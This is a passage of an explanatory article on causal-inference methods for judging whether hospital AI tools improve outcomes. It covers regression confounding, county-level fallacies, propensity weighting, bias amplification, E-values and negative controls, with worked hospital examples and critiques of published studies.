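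The clearest sign of confounding is that the study's largest standardised coefficient, nearly twice the one for adjusted admissions, is for the share of revenue from shared-risk contracts. Under these contracts, a hospital gains or loses money depending on how much its patients' care costs. Staff-scheduling software doesn't change a hospital's contracts with insurers, but hospitals that carry this risk have a reason to buy tools that forecast demand, and they tend to be organised and well connected. The AI score seems to pick out such hospitals, and the AI coefficient in any regression using the score would then include the effects of whatever else they do.

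Aydin and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems themselves. They write that hospitals with more patients may simply be more likely to buy AI, that higher expenses do not mean AI raised costs, and that they left out ownership, staff skills and the mix of patients. Ownership alone could matter a good deal, given the wide gap in AI use that Friebel and colleagues found between non-profit hospitals and for-profit ones outside private equity. Aydin and colleagues also warn against a causal reading in their conclusion. But these warnings are in the discussion and conclusion, while in the summary at the top of the paper they associate AI adoption with "operational efficiency".

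The variance inflation factor, a standard check for collinearity, is 1.06 in most of the paper's models. The researchers correctly conclude that AI use and bed size are not too closely correlated for the models to separate their effects. But the check concerns only the two variables in the model, so it cannot detect missing confounders.

### Other studies of AI and hospital results

Several other studies compare places with more and less AI at one point in time. *Determinants and performance outcomes of artificial intelligence adoption* (Pham, Zhang, Gao and Zhu, 2024) compares 941 hospital-years with AI to 941 without. According to Aydin and colleagues, it links AI to higher revenue and productivity but does not examine operating costs. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI was profitable, since a hospital gains nothing financially if its costs rise as much as its revenue.

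*AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* (2025) compares counties rather than hospitals. It combines AHA data with Medicare quality measures and federal death statistics, and finds fewer deaths among older people in counties whose hospitals use more AI. Johnson's doctoral dissertation, *The great equalizer* (2026), takes a similar approach to all 3,143 US counties and also looks at robotics. The preprint *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* covers 3,092 hospitals and is mainly about where AI is in use. A systematic review by Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), describes a study that compared hospitals' AI use with 70 Medicare quality indicators.

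| Study | What it compares | Design and controls | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and co-authors | 941 hospital-years with AI and 941 without | Logistic and ordinary regression | Higher revenue and productivity with AI |
| Aydin and colleagues | 2,979 hospitals in 2022 | Ordinary regression with bed-size category as the only control | More admissions and patient days, higher expenses |
| *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* | US counties | Cross-sectional, linking hospital, Medicare and death data | Fewer deaths among older people and fewer readmissions, but more high-risk opioid prescribing and septic shock |
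| Johnson | 3,143 counties in 2024 | Controls for policy, environment, health behaviour, social and economic factors, population and region | Fewer years of life lost where hospitals automate routine tasks or use robots |
| *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* | 3,092 hospitals, with 2023 survey data and 2023–2025 quality data | Regression that lets each factor's weight vary from place to place | AI use is clustered, and what predicts it varies by region |
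| Study described by Conteh and colleagues | AI use and 70 Medicare indicators, 2022–2025 | Associations across many indicators | Favourable for some indicators, unfavourable for others |

The last two rows use Medicare quality measures from overlapping years, so any agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

The county study of older people describes "improvements" in mortality from pneumonia and heart failure, but its cross-sectional data can show only that some counties have lower rates than others. Its favourable results also include vaccination rates among hospital staff. As with shared-risk revenue, it is hard to see how a clinical AI tool would raise these rates, but a well-organised hospital could easily both adopt AI and vaccinate its staff. The unfavourable results are also hard to interpret, because hospitals with a sepsis alert may find and record more cases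 of septic shock, and hospitals with more advanced services may receive more of them.

### County averages

A relationship between county averages need not hold for the hospitals or patients inside the counties. Assuming that it does is the ecological fallacy. In this example, AI hospitals do slightly worse than their neighbours everywhere:

| | Richer county | Poorer county |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated in AI hospitals | 60% | 20% |
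| Mortality in AI hospitals | 9% | 13% |
| Mortality in other hospitals | 8% | 12% |
| County average | 8.6% | 12.2% |

In both counties, patients in AI hospitals die slightly more often than other patients. But mortality is 3.6 points lower in the county with more AI, so a straight line through the two county averages implies that moving every patient to an AI hospital would save nine lives per hundred. The top and bottom rows alone are not enough to detect this error.

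AI use in US counties follows a geographic pattern that many other things share. Liu found high clinical AI scores clustered along metropolitan corridors in the Northeast and parts of the West Coast, and low scores across parts of the South, Appalachia and the Great Plains. Death rates in much of the South and Appalachia were high long before hospitals had AI. Johnson controls for region and many local conditions, which should remove part of this confounding, but the controls are county averages.

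The size of one result suggests that a lot of confounding remains after adjustment. Johnson associated hospitals' use of AI to automate routine tasks with 933 fewer years of life lost before age 75 per 100,000 people. In a county of 100,000, that equals 31 people a year dying at 75 instead of 45. Many premature deaths come from overdoses, accidents and cancers that no automated hospital task would prevent. The estimate is also about twice the 470 years that Johnson found for robotics. Counties whose hospitals automate tasks are probably better off in ways that the controls only partly capture.

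People also cross county lines for care. Johnson calculates that about 71% of Americans live within 30 minutes of a hospital with AI, and many of them must live in a county without one. Deaths are generally counted in the county where the person lived, so a county's death statistics cover a partly different group of people from the patients its AI hospital treats.

County data do have the advantage that moving a patient between hospitals in the same county doesn't change the county's total. In the earlier example, a referral centre looked worse than the local hospital that sent it severe cases, although it gave better care. If both are in the same county, the county had 131 deaths among 2,200 patients, and would have had 140 if everyone had received the local hospital's standard of care. The county figure therefore correctly favours the referral centre's care, but using it means comparing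 counties, which also differ in other ways.

### Controlling for too much

Adjusting for some variables makes an estimate worse. The most common are mediators, such as time to antibiotics, and adjusting for them is called over-adjustment.

Suppose 14% of sepsis patients die if they get antibiotics early and 20% die if they get them late. Without an alert, 40% of patients get antibiotics early, and 17.6% of all patients die. With an alert, 70% get them early, and 15.8% of all patients die, so the alert prevents 18 deaths per thousand patients. If the analyst controls for early treatment, the regression compares patients with and without the alert separately among those treated early (14% against 14%) and those treated late (20% against 20%), so the estimated effect of the alert is zero.

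Adjusting for treatment time can make a sepsis alert appear harmful, because it compares hospitals that use the alert with exceptional hospitals that don't. A hospital that treats sepsis quickly without an alert probably has very attentive staff, who are good at other things too. A hospital that needs the alert to reach the same speed may have ordinary staff.

Over-adjustment can also flatter AI, as when an analyst adjusts for recorded severity after note-writing software has led staff to record more illnesses.

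Common hospital-level controls such as admissions, length of stay, staffing levels and expenses are risky because AI could change any of them, but each also reflects conditions from before the hospital had AI. Leaving out admissions omits a confounder, while including them may block part of AI's effect. The usual solution is to use values from before adoption. This is difficult with the 2022 checkboxes because they record whether a hospital used AI that year, not when it started. A 2021 staffing figure may already be affected by a tool installed in 2020.

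### Comparing hospitals that have no counterpart

A regression returns an estimate even when hospitals that adopted AI hardly resemble those that did not. It does this by extrapolating from one kind of hospital to another, so the estimate is reliable only if the fitted relationship holds for both.

Suppose two of four hospitals adopt an AI tool that has no effect on mortality. The two non-adopters have 50 and 150 beds, with mortality of 14% and 12%. The adopters have 300 and 400 beds, and both have mortality of 11%, because the advantage of size runs out at around 300 beds. A regression that controls for beds fits a single slope to both pairs, a fall of one percentage point for every 100 beds. The adopters have 250 more beds on average, so the model predicts that their mortality will be 2.5 points lower. It is only 2 points lower, so the regression estimates that AI raised mortality by half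 a point, an error caused entirely by assuming that mortality falls in a straight line as beds increase.

More data would not help if it still included no 350-bed hospitals without AI. The next section covers the overlap condition, which addresses this problem. Fitting a curve or grouping hospitals by size would reduce the error within the size range that includes hospitals both with and without AI.

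The preprint *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* raises a similar doubt about geography, because it found that the factors behind AI use vary between regions. A national model that gives hospital size a single weight, for example, assumes that size matters equally everywhere, so it can correct too much in one region and too little in another. Clustering also makes results look more certain than they are. If neighbouring hospitals, or hospitals in one chain, make the same choice for the same reasons, 3,092 hospitals provide much less information than 3,092 independent decisions would, and a standard error that ignores this is too small.

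### Many outcomes at once

With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a tool that does nothing has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" result on each outcome. For 70 indicators, that is an average of 3.5 false findings, some favourable and some not. If the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97%. Good results on some of the 70 Medicare indicators and bad results on others are therefore roughly what one would expect if AI did nothing, but also if it helped in some areas and harmed in others. Conteh and colleagues' summary of the mixed results is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing the number of significant indicators with 3.5 would be more informative than looking at any single one.

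A simple correction for multiple testing divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 16 outcomes in the 2,979-hospital study, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.003. Twelve of the AI coefficients were significant at 0.05, and ten remain significant at 0.003. The two that drop out are for the number of patients on an average day (p = 0.011) and total inpatient days (p = 0.013), the two outcomes most closely tied to how full the beds are.

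Johnson instead reports q-values, which estimate the share of false positives among all results at least as strong as the one in question. The result for automated tasks has a q-value of 0.06, so about 6% of results at least that strong would be false positives. The q-value for robotics is 0.024.

Such corrections account only for chance, not for confounding. With thousands of hospitals, a small bias is enough to make a result highly significant, and that bias will affect every outcome on which well-off hospitals do better. Agreement between outcomes adds little evidence. The six volume measures in the 2,979-hospital study are nearly the same measure, so a type of hospital that scores high on one will score high on the rest.

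The opposite problem is leaving results out. Aydin and colleagues disclose that they omitted two payment outcomes from their coefficient tables because the models as a whole were not significant. They inferred that AI use had no meaningful association with these outcomes, but the overall test covers AI use and bed size together, and one of the two models, with 740 hospitals, narrowly missed the threshold at p = 0.053. Reporting the estimates with their margins of error would be more useful to readers. Similarly, they describe the link between AI use and expenses as less consistent when nursing home costs are excluded. That model has only 309 hospitals, and its estimate (0.311, give or take about 0.33) is compatible with the 0.483 in the whole sample.

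### Old tools and late outcomes

Aydin and colleagues' July 2026 paper uses survey answers about demand forecasting and shift planning in 2022, before generative AI was common in hospitals. Whatever the coefficients mean, a hospital deciding now whether to buy a note-writing tool can learn almost nothing from them.

A more subtle error occurs when a study pairs an early survey with later outcomes. By one count, 18.7% of hospitals used at least one of the five AI tools in 2022, and Richwine and colleagues put AI use at 81% in 2025. The two surveys define AI differently, but if their definitions matched and the early adopters all kept their tools, about three-quarters of 2022's "non-adopters" would have been using AI by 2025. If a tool lowered mortality by two percentage points wherever it was in use, hospitals labelled by their 2022 answers would differ by only about half a point in 2025 data.

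Outcome data can also predate the AI. Medicare's 30-day death rates pool about three years of patients, and the agency publishes them roughly a year after the period ends. Rates published in 2023 describe patients treated before 2023, many of them before their hospital had the AI it reported in that year's survey. AI can't have affected patients treated before the hospital had it, so a link between the two would point to selection.

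### When regression is enough

Regression adjustment gives a sound estimate when the analyst knows why some hospitals got the AI and others did not, and has data on those reasons. Suppose a health system installs an alert in 70% of its large hospitals and 30% of its small ones, and within each size group, which hospitals get it depends only on when the supplier's engineers are free. Size is then the only confounder, so an analyst who knows this can get a sound estimate by controlling for size. A researcher with a national survey is in a much weaker position, because they have to guess the reasons behind thousands of separate decisions.

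It also helps if the effect is large compared with any plausible bias. The omitted-variable formula turns this into a calculation, often called a sensitivity analysis. If a regression finds mortality one point lower among adopters, the analyst asks what missing factor could produce the whole gap:

| How much more common the factor is among adopters | Effect on mortality needed to explain a one-point gap |
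|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 10 points |
| 25 percentage points | 4 points |
| 50 percentage points | 2 points |

These figures apply after adjustment for the controls. A characteristic that lowers mortality by four points and is 25 percentage points more common among adopters, even among hospitals with the same size, ownership and location, would be hard to overlook. Teaching status accounts for about 0.07 points, by the earlier rough estimate. Several moderate factors together could still produce as large a gap, particularly if they all come from good management. A gap of a tenth of a point could come from almost anything, even if its p-value is very small.

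An analyst can also test the model on an outcome that the AI cannot have affected. If adopters still look better after adjustment, as they did on shared-risk contracts and staff vaccination, the controls are inadequate, and the estimates for mortality or cost probably contain the same bias. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because vaccination rates and sepsis deaths do not have identical confounders.

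## What does propensity matching add, and what does it leave hidden?

Propensity matching compares each adopter only with non-adopters that were about as likely to adopt AI, so it does not have to extrapolate from one kind of hospital to another. The propensity score is the probability that a hospital adopts AI, given its measured characteristics:

e(x) = Pr(A = 1 | X = x)

As before, A = 1 means that a hospital has adopted AI, and x is a particular set of hospital characteristics, such as 250 beds, non-profit status and membership in a hospital system.

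With propensity scores, the analyst doesn't have to match hospitals on every characteristic. Ten yes/no characteristics can combine in 1,024 ways, so in a survey of 2,000 hospitals many adopters would have no non-adopter with the same combination. Adopters and non-adopters with the same true score have similar distributions of the measured characteristics, as Austin (2009) explains in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*. The two hospitals in a matched pair can still differ. A large independent hospital and a small system member could both have a score of 0.6, but across many such pairs the two groups should contain similar shares of large hospitals and system members.

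### The steps, with eleven hospitals

The analyst starts with characteristics measured before the hospitals adopted AI. A logistic regression then estimates the scores, for example:

log(e / (1 − e)) = −1.5 + 2 × (system member) + 1 × (large)

Under this equation, a small independent hospital scores 0.18 and a large system member scores 0.82. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) recommends grouping hospitals with similar scores and comparing predicted with actual adoption. If only 40% of the hospitals with scores near 0.6 adopted AI, the model is wrong and the comparison groups will not balance.

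Suppose a study of eleven hospitals matches on size alone, so each hospital's propensity score is the share of hospitals in its size group that adopted AI.

| Size | Adopters | Non-adopters | Score | Adopters' mortality | Non-adopters' mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 13% | 14% |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 10% | 12% |
| Large | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 8% | no hospitals |

Mortality averages 10.2% at the five adopters and 13.3% at the six non-adopters, a raw gap of 3.1 points. To estimate the effect on adopters, the analyst can give each adopter a weight of 1 and each non-adopter a weight of e/(1 − e), which is 0.25 for a small non-adopter and 1.5 for a medium one. The four small non-adopters then count as one hospital and the two medium ones as three, matching the mix of small and medium adopters. Their weighted mortality is (1 × 14 + 3 × 12) / 4 = 12.5%. The four small and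 medium adopters average 10.75%, so the estimated mortality is 1.75 points lower with AI.

The large adopter has no counterpart, so the analyst has to drop it, and the estimate of 1.75 points now covers only the small and medium adopters. If AI did nothing for the large hospital, the effect on all five adopters is 1.4 points. If it saved four patients in every hundred there, the effect is 2.2 points. The data cannot show what AI did there, so a report that calls 1.75 the effect on "hospitals that adopted AI" is overstating the evidence. Li and colleagues point out that the group left after such exclusions can differ from study to study, so two careful studies may disagree because they describe different hospitals.

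Lack of overlap is a problem in the national data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 284 large hospitals in its 2024 survey data used predictive AI. That leaves about 11 non-adopters to compare with more than 270 adopters, even before matching on anything besides size. A year earlier, 10% of large hospitals were non-adopters. Of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues studied in 2025, 1,827 used some form of AI and 376 did not. Pairing each adopter with a different non-adopter would leave about four-fifths of the adopters unmatched.

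Weighting keeps more hospitals than matching but can depend heavily on a few of them. A non-adopter with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a score of 0.96 has a weight of 24. In a group of 100 non-adopters, 90 with a score of 0.2 and ten with a score of 0.95, the ten have a weight of 19 each and carry nearly 90% of the total. The 100 hospitals then contain about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, by a standard approximation (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). A large hospital that still had no AI in 2024 may also be unusual, perhaps because it was short of money or halfway through replacing its records system.

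One remedy is to discard hospitals with extreme scores, such as those below 0.1 or above 0.9. Li and colleagues cite an example in which this rule removed 90% of the sample. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* also describes a less strict version that begins by removing only cases outside the range of scores that both groups share.

Li and colleagues propose overlap weights instead. Each adopter gets a weight of 1 − e and each non-adopter a weight of e, so no weight exceeds 1, and hospitals almost certain to adopt, or almost certain not to, count very little. In the eleven-hospital example, the estimate is 1.6 points and the large adopter's weight is zero. A regression that controls for the three size groups also gives 1.6 because it implicitly uses the same weights. The result describes hospitals that could have either adopted or not, which may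 be the most useful group for a hospital that is still undecided.

### Checking balance

Before looking at outcomes, the analyst checks whether the two groups now resemble each other. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference:

(mean of adopters − mean of non-adopters) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. For a yes/no characteristic with share p, the variance is p(1 − p). By the earlier estimate, 84% of hospitals using predictive AI and 33% of the others belonged to systems in 2024, a standardised difference of 1.2. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* repeats the common rule that a difference below 0.1 is negligible.

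A significance test is a poor check of balance because its result depends on the number of hospitals. If 60% of adopters and 50% of non-adopters are system members, the standardised difference is 0.2. That gap is highly significant with 1,000 hospitals in each group, but with 40 in each, p is about 0.37. An analyst who discards most of the sample can therefore pass the test without making the groups any more alike. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 papers in leading medical journals and found that about a fifth reported no check of balance. Among the rest, significance tests were the most common check.

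The 0.1 rule doesn't account for how strongly a characteristic affects the outcome. If one standard deviation of patient severity changes mortality by five percentage points, a difference of 0.1 leaves a bias of half a percentage point. When such an important characteristic remains unbalanced, the analyst revises the propensity score model, matches again, and compares outcomes only when the groups are close enough.

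### What matching does better than regression

Matching does not extrapolate. In the earlier example of four hospitals, regression estimated a harm that did not exist. Matching would have found no acceptable pairs and correctly produced no estimate.

Matching also makes the imbalance between adopters and non-adopters visible. A balance table shows how far apart the groups were and how many hospitals the analyst had to drop. The coefficients in a regression table don't show that nearly every large hospital is an adopter.

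A third advantage of matching is that analysts can settle the comparison group before looking at the outcome data, a separation that Li and colleagues treat as a principle. Someone running regressions sees the estimated effect of AI after every change to the controls and can stop, perhaps without meaning to, at a version they like. The separation works only if analysts keep to it, and outside readers can check this only if the plan was public beforehand.

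Propensity matching does not remove bias from characteristics that nobody measured. In the example of 200 hospitals, matching on size leaves the same bias of about 2.0 points as controlling for size did, even though the standardised difference for size is exactly zero. Regression, matching and weighting on the same variables give equivalent answers in large enough samples, as Pearl (2012) notes in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*. The same limit applies when the units are patients rather than hospitals, as in the English stroke analysis covered later.

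### When a better score makes the answer worse

Pearl shows that it isn't safe to put everything that predicts adoption into the propensity score. A characteristic that affects the outcome only through adoption is called an instrument, and matching on one increases whatever bias remains from unmeasured confounders.

Suppose 400 hospitals are split equally between Epic and other records vendors, and half of the hospitals in each group are well managed. Mortality is 10% in well-managed hospitals and 13% in the others. Neither AI nor the vendor affects mortality. The analyst knows each hospital's vendor but has no data on management.

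| Number adopting AI | Well managed | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Other vendors | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Of the 200 adopters, 120 (60%) are well managed, compared with 80 (40%) of the 200 non-adopters. The adopters' mortality is therefore 0.6 points lower, and the whole difference is selection bias. The analyst then matches on vendor. Among Epic hospitals, 95 of 170 adopters (56%) are well managed, but only 5 of 30 non-adopters (17%) are. The gap in the share of well-managed hospitals has grown from 20 percentage points to 39, and it is also 39 among hospitals with other vendors. After matching, AI appears to lower mortality by 1.2 points.

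Pearl's formula for linear models gives the same answer:

bias after adjusting = bias before / (1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between the instrument and adoption. Here c is 0.7, so the bias is multiplied by 1.96.

The reason is that many hospitals in the example have AI only because they happened to use Epic, which has nothing to do with how well they are run, so their adoption of AI is close to random. Matching on vendor removes this harmless variation, and management then accounts for more of the variation that remains. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) gives a similar explanation, that a study is closer to a randomised experiment when it does not adjust for the instrument, here the vendor. The paper extends the result well beyond linear models, though both it and Pearl find exceptions.

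The records vendor is the obvious candidate for an instrument in hospital AI because it is strongly linked to adoption. In 2024, 90% of Epic hospitals and 50% of others used predictive AI, and about half of hospitals were on Epic, so c is roughly 0.44. Matching on vendor would then enlarge the remaining bias by about a quarter, far less than in the example.

The vendor probably affects patients in other ways too. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for simulated patients and record whether the software flags them. Across 2,314 hospitals, the vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores, and after adjustment the most common vendor's customers scored 11 points higher than those of small vendors. The paper does not name the vendors. *Comparing the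 effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* found much smaller gaps between four vendors, whose average scores for 2017 to 2019 ranged from 62.6% to 65.9%, while hospitals using the same vendor scored anywhere from 24% to 100%.

Beauvais, Kruse and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Electronic Health Record Vendors With Hospital Financial and Quality Performance*, studied 2,667 hospitals and found that using Epic was associated with better overall Medicare performance scores and better patient experience but worse safety scores. The differences were about 2 or 3 percent of the scale. These are correlations too, and hospitals that can afford Epic can also afford other things that might affect their scores.

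As a rough calculation, suppose unmeasured differences make adopters' mortality look 0.4 points lower than it should. Matching on vendor raises that bias to 0.5 points. But about 66% of adopters and 18% of non-adopters would be Epic hospitals, so if Epic hospitals had mortality 0.2 points lower for reasons other than AI, leaving the vendor out would also add 0.1 points of bias, and the two choices would be equally bad. With a larger difference, matching on vendor would be less biased. Since even a small link between vendor and mortality is enough to favor matching, including the vendor is probably the better default for mortality. An analyst who is unsure can report the estimate both ways.

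Statisticians have disagreed about which variables belong in a propensity score. Donald Rubin, who helped invent the score, called leaving out measured characteristics "non-scientific ad hockery", as Pearl quotes him. Li and colleagues also favour a rich score model over a sparse one. Pearl replies that analysts should choose variables for their effect on the outcome, and *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) warns that selecting strong predictors of treatment reduces bias reliably only when the full set of confounders is available. In national hospital data it never is, because no management score exists. A score model that predicts AI adoption almost perfectly is therefore a bad sign, since it leaves little overlap between adopters and non-adopters and may amplify bias from unmeasured confounders.

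Pearl also uses the problem as a test. If an analyst has good grounds for thinking a variable is a true instrument, and adjusting for it changes the estimate, there is probably unmeasured confounding. In the 400-hospital example, the jump from 0.6 to 1.2 would be a sign of it.

### A pilot with 125 volunteers

Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied propensity matching carefully to clinicians in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. The University of Chicago Medical Center offered an AI scribe made by Abridge to all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice professionals for three months from July 2024. Those who wanted it signed up and took an hour's training. The study compared 125 users with 478 clinicians who did not take part.

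The volunteers were different from the start, as the records for April to June show. The last column uses the formula given above.

| Before the pilot | Users | Non-users | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic proficiency score | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.51 |
| Physicians | 93.6% | 77.4% | 0.47 |
| Women | 66.4% | 55.9% | 0.22 |
| Primary care | 27.2% | 18.8% | 0.20 |
| Hours to complete a visit's record | 85.9 | 61.6 | 0.14 |
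| Appointments per month | 105.3 | 96.4 | 0.11 |

(The published table labels its differences as standardised, but the yes/no rows contain plain gaps between proportions. It gives 0.16 for physicians, which makes that imbalance look a third of its real size.)

Pearlman and colleagues estimated each clinician's propensity score from sex, specialty, experience, location, type of clinician and six measures of earlier work habits, then applied overlap weights. Every difference in the table fell to zero because, as Li and colleagues prove, overlap weights from a logistic model always balance the average of each variable in the model exactly. The zeros therefore don't show whether the groups were balanced on variables outside the model.

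The weights also changed which clinicians the result describes. Pearlman and colleagues write that they were estimating the average effect among the entire population, but 92% of the weighted group were physicians, compared with 81% of all 603 clinicians. Only about a fifth of clinicians used the scribe, so most propensity scores were low. The weighted group therefore looks much like the volunteers, and the estimate is close to the effect on clinicians who chose to use the scribe.

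Users spent 8.5% (about 2.4 minutes) less time in the health record per appointment than weighted non-users, and 15.9% (about 1.8 minutes) less time writing notes. After-hours documentation, appointment length, monthly appointments and time to complete a record did not differ significantly.

The last of these shows why the comparison group was useful. Users' median time to complete a record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, which would have looked like a large benefit in a before-and-after study. But non-users took 16.9 hours before the pilot and 17.7 during it, so users went from well behind them to about level. The scribe may have caused the improvement, or clinicians may have volunteered when they were behind on paperwork and then caught up without its help. After weighting, the estimate still favoured the scribe, but the difference could be due to chance.

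The results on note-writing are more convincing because the propensity score includes how long each clinician had spent on notes in the previous three months, so a lasting habit of writing short notes cannot explain the difference. A hidden factor would have to have started with the pilot, such as a new resolve to write less, or affect how volunteers respond to a new tool. Pearlman and colleagues mention an "early adopter" type, and they had no data on how complex the patients were or on who used dictation software. A hospital that required everyone to use the scribe should expect a smaller gain if the remaining clinicians are less keen.

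Comparing users by how often they used the scribe adds a second layer of selection. The scribe recorded only 48% of users' visits. Those who used it for more than 80% of visits cut their median time in the record by 5.9 minutes, while those who used it for fewer than 18% had no significant change. But the heavy users started with a median of 29 minutes per appointment, compared with 22.2 for all users, so they had more time to save and more room to regress to the mean.

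Subgroup claims need similar care. The paper reports that women saved time and men did not, but the estimated savings were 9.8% for women and 5.1% for men, with overlapping intervals. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.28.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Benchmarks against randomised trials, covered later, are the most direct way to find hidden bias. Without one, the E-value offers a calculation. It is the minimum strength that an unmeasured confounder would need, in its links with both AI adoption and the outcome, to explain away an observed association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives it as

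E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

and for a ratio below 1 the analyst first inverts it. The formula comes from a limit on how much damage one confounder can do. If the confounder is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by b, it can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting a and b equal and solving for the value that produces the observed ratio gives E.

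In the 200-hospital example, mortality was 10.8% for adopters and 13.2% for non-adopters. The risk ratio is 0.82, its inverse is 1.22, and E is 1.74. A factor that raises the risk of death by less than 74% could still explain the gap, because E applies to a confounder whose two links are equally strong. If one link is stronger than E, the other can be weaker. Poor resources raised mortality by only 40%, from 10% to 14%, but they explained the whole gap because they were four times as common among non-adopters (80% against 20%). The limit for a = 4 and b = 1.4 is 1.27, which exceeds 1.22.

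The RWJBarnabas mortality result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.82, has a smaller E-value. Because death was common among these patients, the tutorial's conversion uses the square root of the odds ratio, about 0.91, which gives an E-value of 1.44. A change that was 1.5 times as common after the rollout as before and cut the risk of death by a third could be enough to explain the result. A single staffing change is unlikely to have had so large an effect, but those hospitals changed several things at once.

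Critics of E-values have four main complaints. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) responds to most of them. VanderWeele is one of the E-value's inventors.

The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so two studies with the same ratio have the same E-value even if one adjusted for forty characteristics and the other for none. It therefore can't settle whether unmeasured confounding explains a result. VanderWeele and Mathur agree that there is no universal cut-off. They advise comparing the E-value with the links between the measured characteristics and the outcome. If the strongest measured risk factor has a ratio of 1.3, an unmeasured one of 1.7 is less plausible.

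Researchers also report E-values selectively. In a review by Blum and colleagues of 87 papers that used E-values, 38% gave the E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. When the interval includes "no effect", its E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed for the interval to include no effect. At least a quarter of the papers that dismissed confounding as unlikely had such an interval. In their response to the review, VanderWeele and Mathur want journals to require some sensitivity analysis from every observational study, so that researchers cannot leave it out when the result is inconvenient.

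Researchers can also report an E-value instead of considering what the confounder might be. Only 39% of the papers named a possible confounder. VanderWeele and Mathur accept the criticism, but note that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

The most important objection to E-values for hospitals is that confounders tend to be missing together. VanderWeele and Mathur concede that when several are missing, even a large E-value is weak evidence, and that when three or four important ones are missing, the data are probably unfit for the question. A national comparison of hospitals with and without AI usually lacks data on management, the reasons for adopting AI, and much of the detail on how ill patients were. For such a comparison, a small E-value may be worth reporting as a warning, but a large one should not reassure readers.

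### Outcomes and hospitals that AI cannot have affected

Staff vaccination, which the previous section used to test a regression, is a negative control outcome, meaning one that AI should not affect. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that the treatment must not cause such an outcome, and that it must share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest.

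For a sepsis alert, one candidate control is the time from a heart-attack patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery. The alert doesn't affect this time, but good managers and enough nurses shorten it. If matched adopters are faster here too, some of their advantage in sepsis deaths probably has the same causes. The hospital's parking income would be useless as a control, because neither the alert nor the quality of care affects it.

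Negative controls can also detect a change in record-keeping. A sepsis alert prompts blood tests, and more tests will turn up more mild anaemia, which the alert does not cause. If recorded anaemia rises at adopting hospitals, staff are testing more, and some of the extra recorded sepsis cases may be mild ones they would once have missed. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* cautions that this inference is safe only when detection is the main suspected bias, since adopting hospitals might be treating more patients with anaemia.

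A biased study can pass a negative control test even when the control shares all the confounders. Bots and colleagues point out that the control outcome may be too rare to show a difference, or that two biases may cancel. Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that shrink an effect, such as surveys that mislabel adopters at random. A failed test doesn't prove confounding either, because measurement error or missing data can also cause a failure, as *Negative controls* points out. Researchers are advised to explain why the control should share the bias of the main comparison, but Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% did so.

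The same logic works with hospitals in place of outcomes. A placebo adopter is a hospital that resembles an adopter but does not have the AI, so any advantage it has must come from something else. Everson and colleagues identified 540 hospitals that in 2024 planned to start using generative AI within a year, and these could serve as placebo adopters. Suppose mortality that year was 11.0% at hospitals using generative AI, 11.2% at those planning to and 12.5% at the rest. Mortality would be 1.5 points lower at the users than at the rest, but it would also be 1.3 points lower at the planners, which had no generative AI. That leaves only 0.2 points that AI might explain.

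The planners are an imperfect placebo group. According to Everson and colleagues' figures, about 28% of them were for-profit hospitals, compared with 3% of the users, so an analyst would have to match on ownership first. Some planners may also have been piloting the tools already, which would make a real effect look like selection.

The Chicago study excluded clinicians who signed up for the scribe but never used it. Comparing their note-writing time with that of the other non-users would have given some idea of the difference associated with volunteering alone. The nearest substitute is the quarter of users who turned the scribe on for fewer than 18% of their visits. Their note-writing time did not change significantly, which suggests that enthusiasm alone did not speed up their notes, though the group had only about 30 people.

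## When does difference-in-differences separate cause from selection?

Regression and matching can remove only the differences between hospitals that someone has measured. Difference-in-differences can remove some unmeasured ones as well, because it compares changes in outcomes rather than their levels. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*, call it the most popular observational method for estimating causal effects in health policy. The Queensland study of nurse staffing relied on the same idea when it compared hospitals under the new law with hospitals outside it. The formula is

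estimate = (adopters' outcome after − adopters' outcome before) − (non-adopters' outcome after − non-adopters' outcome before).

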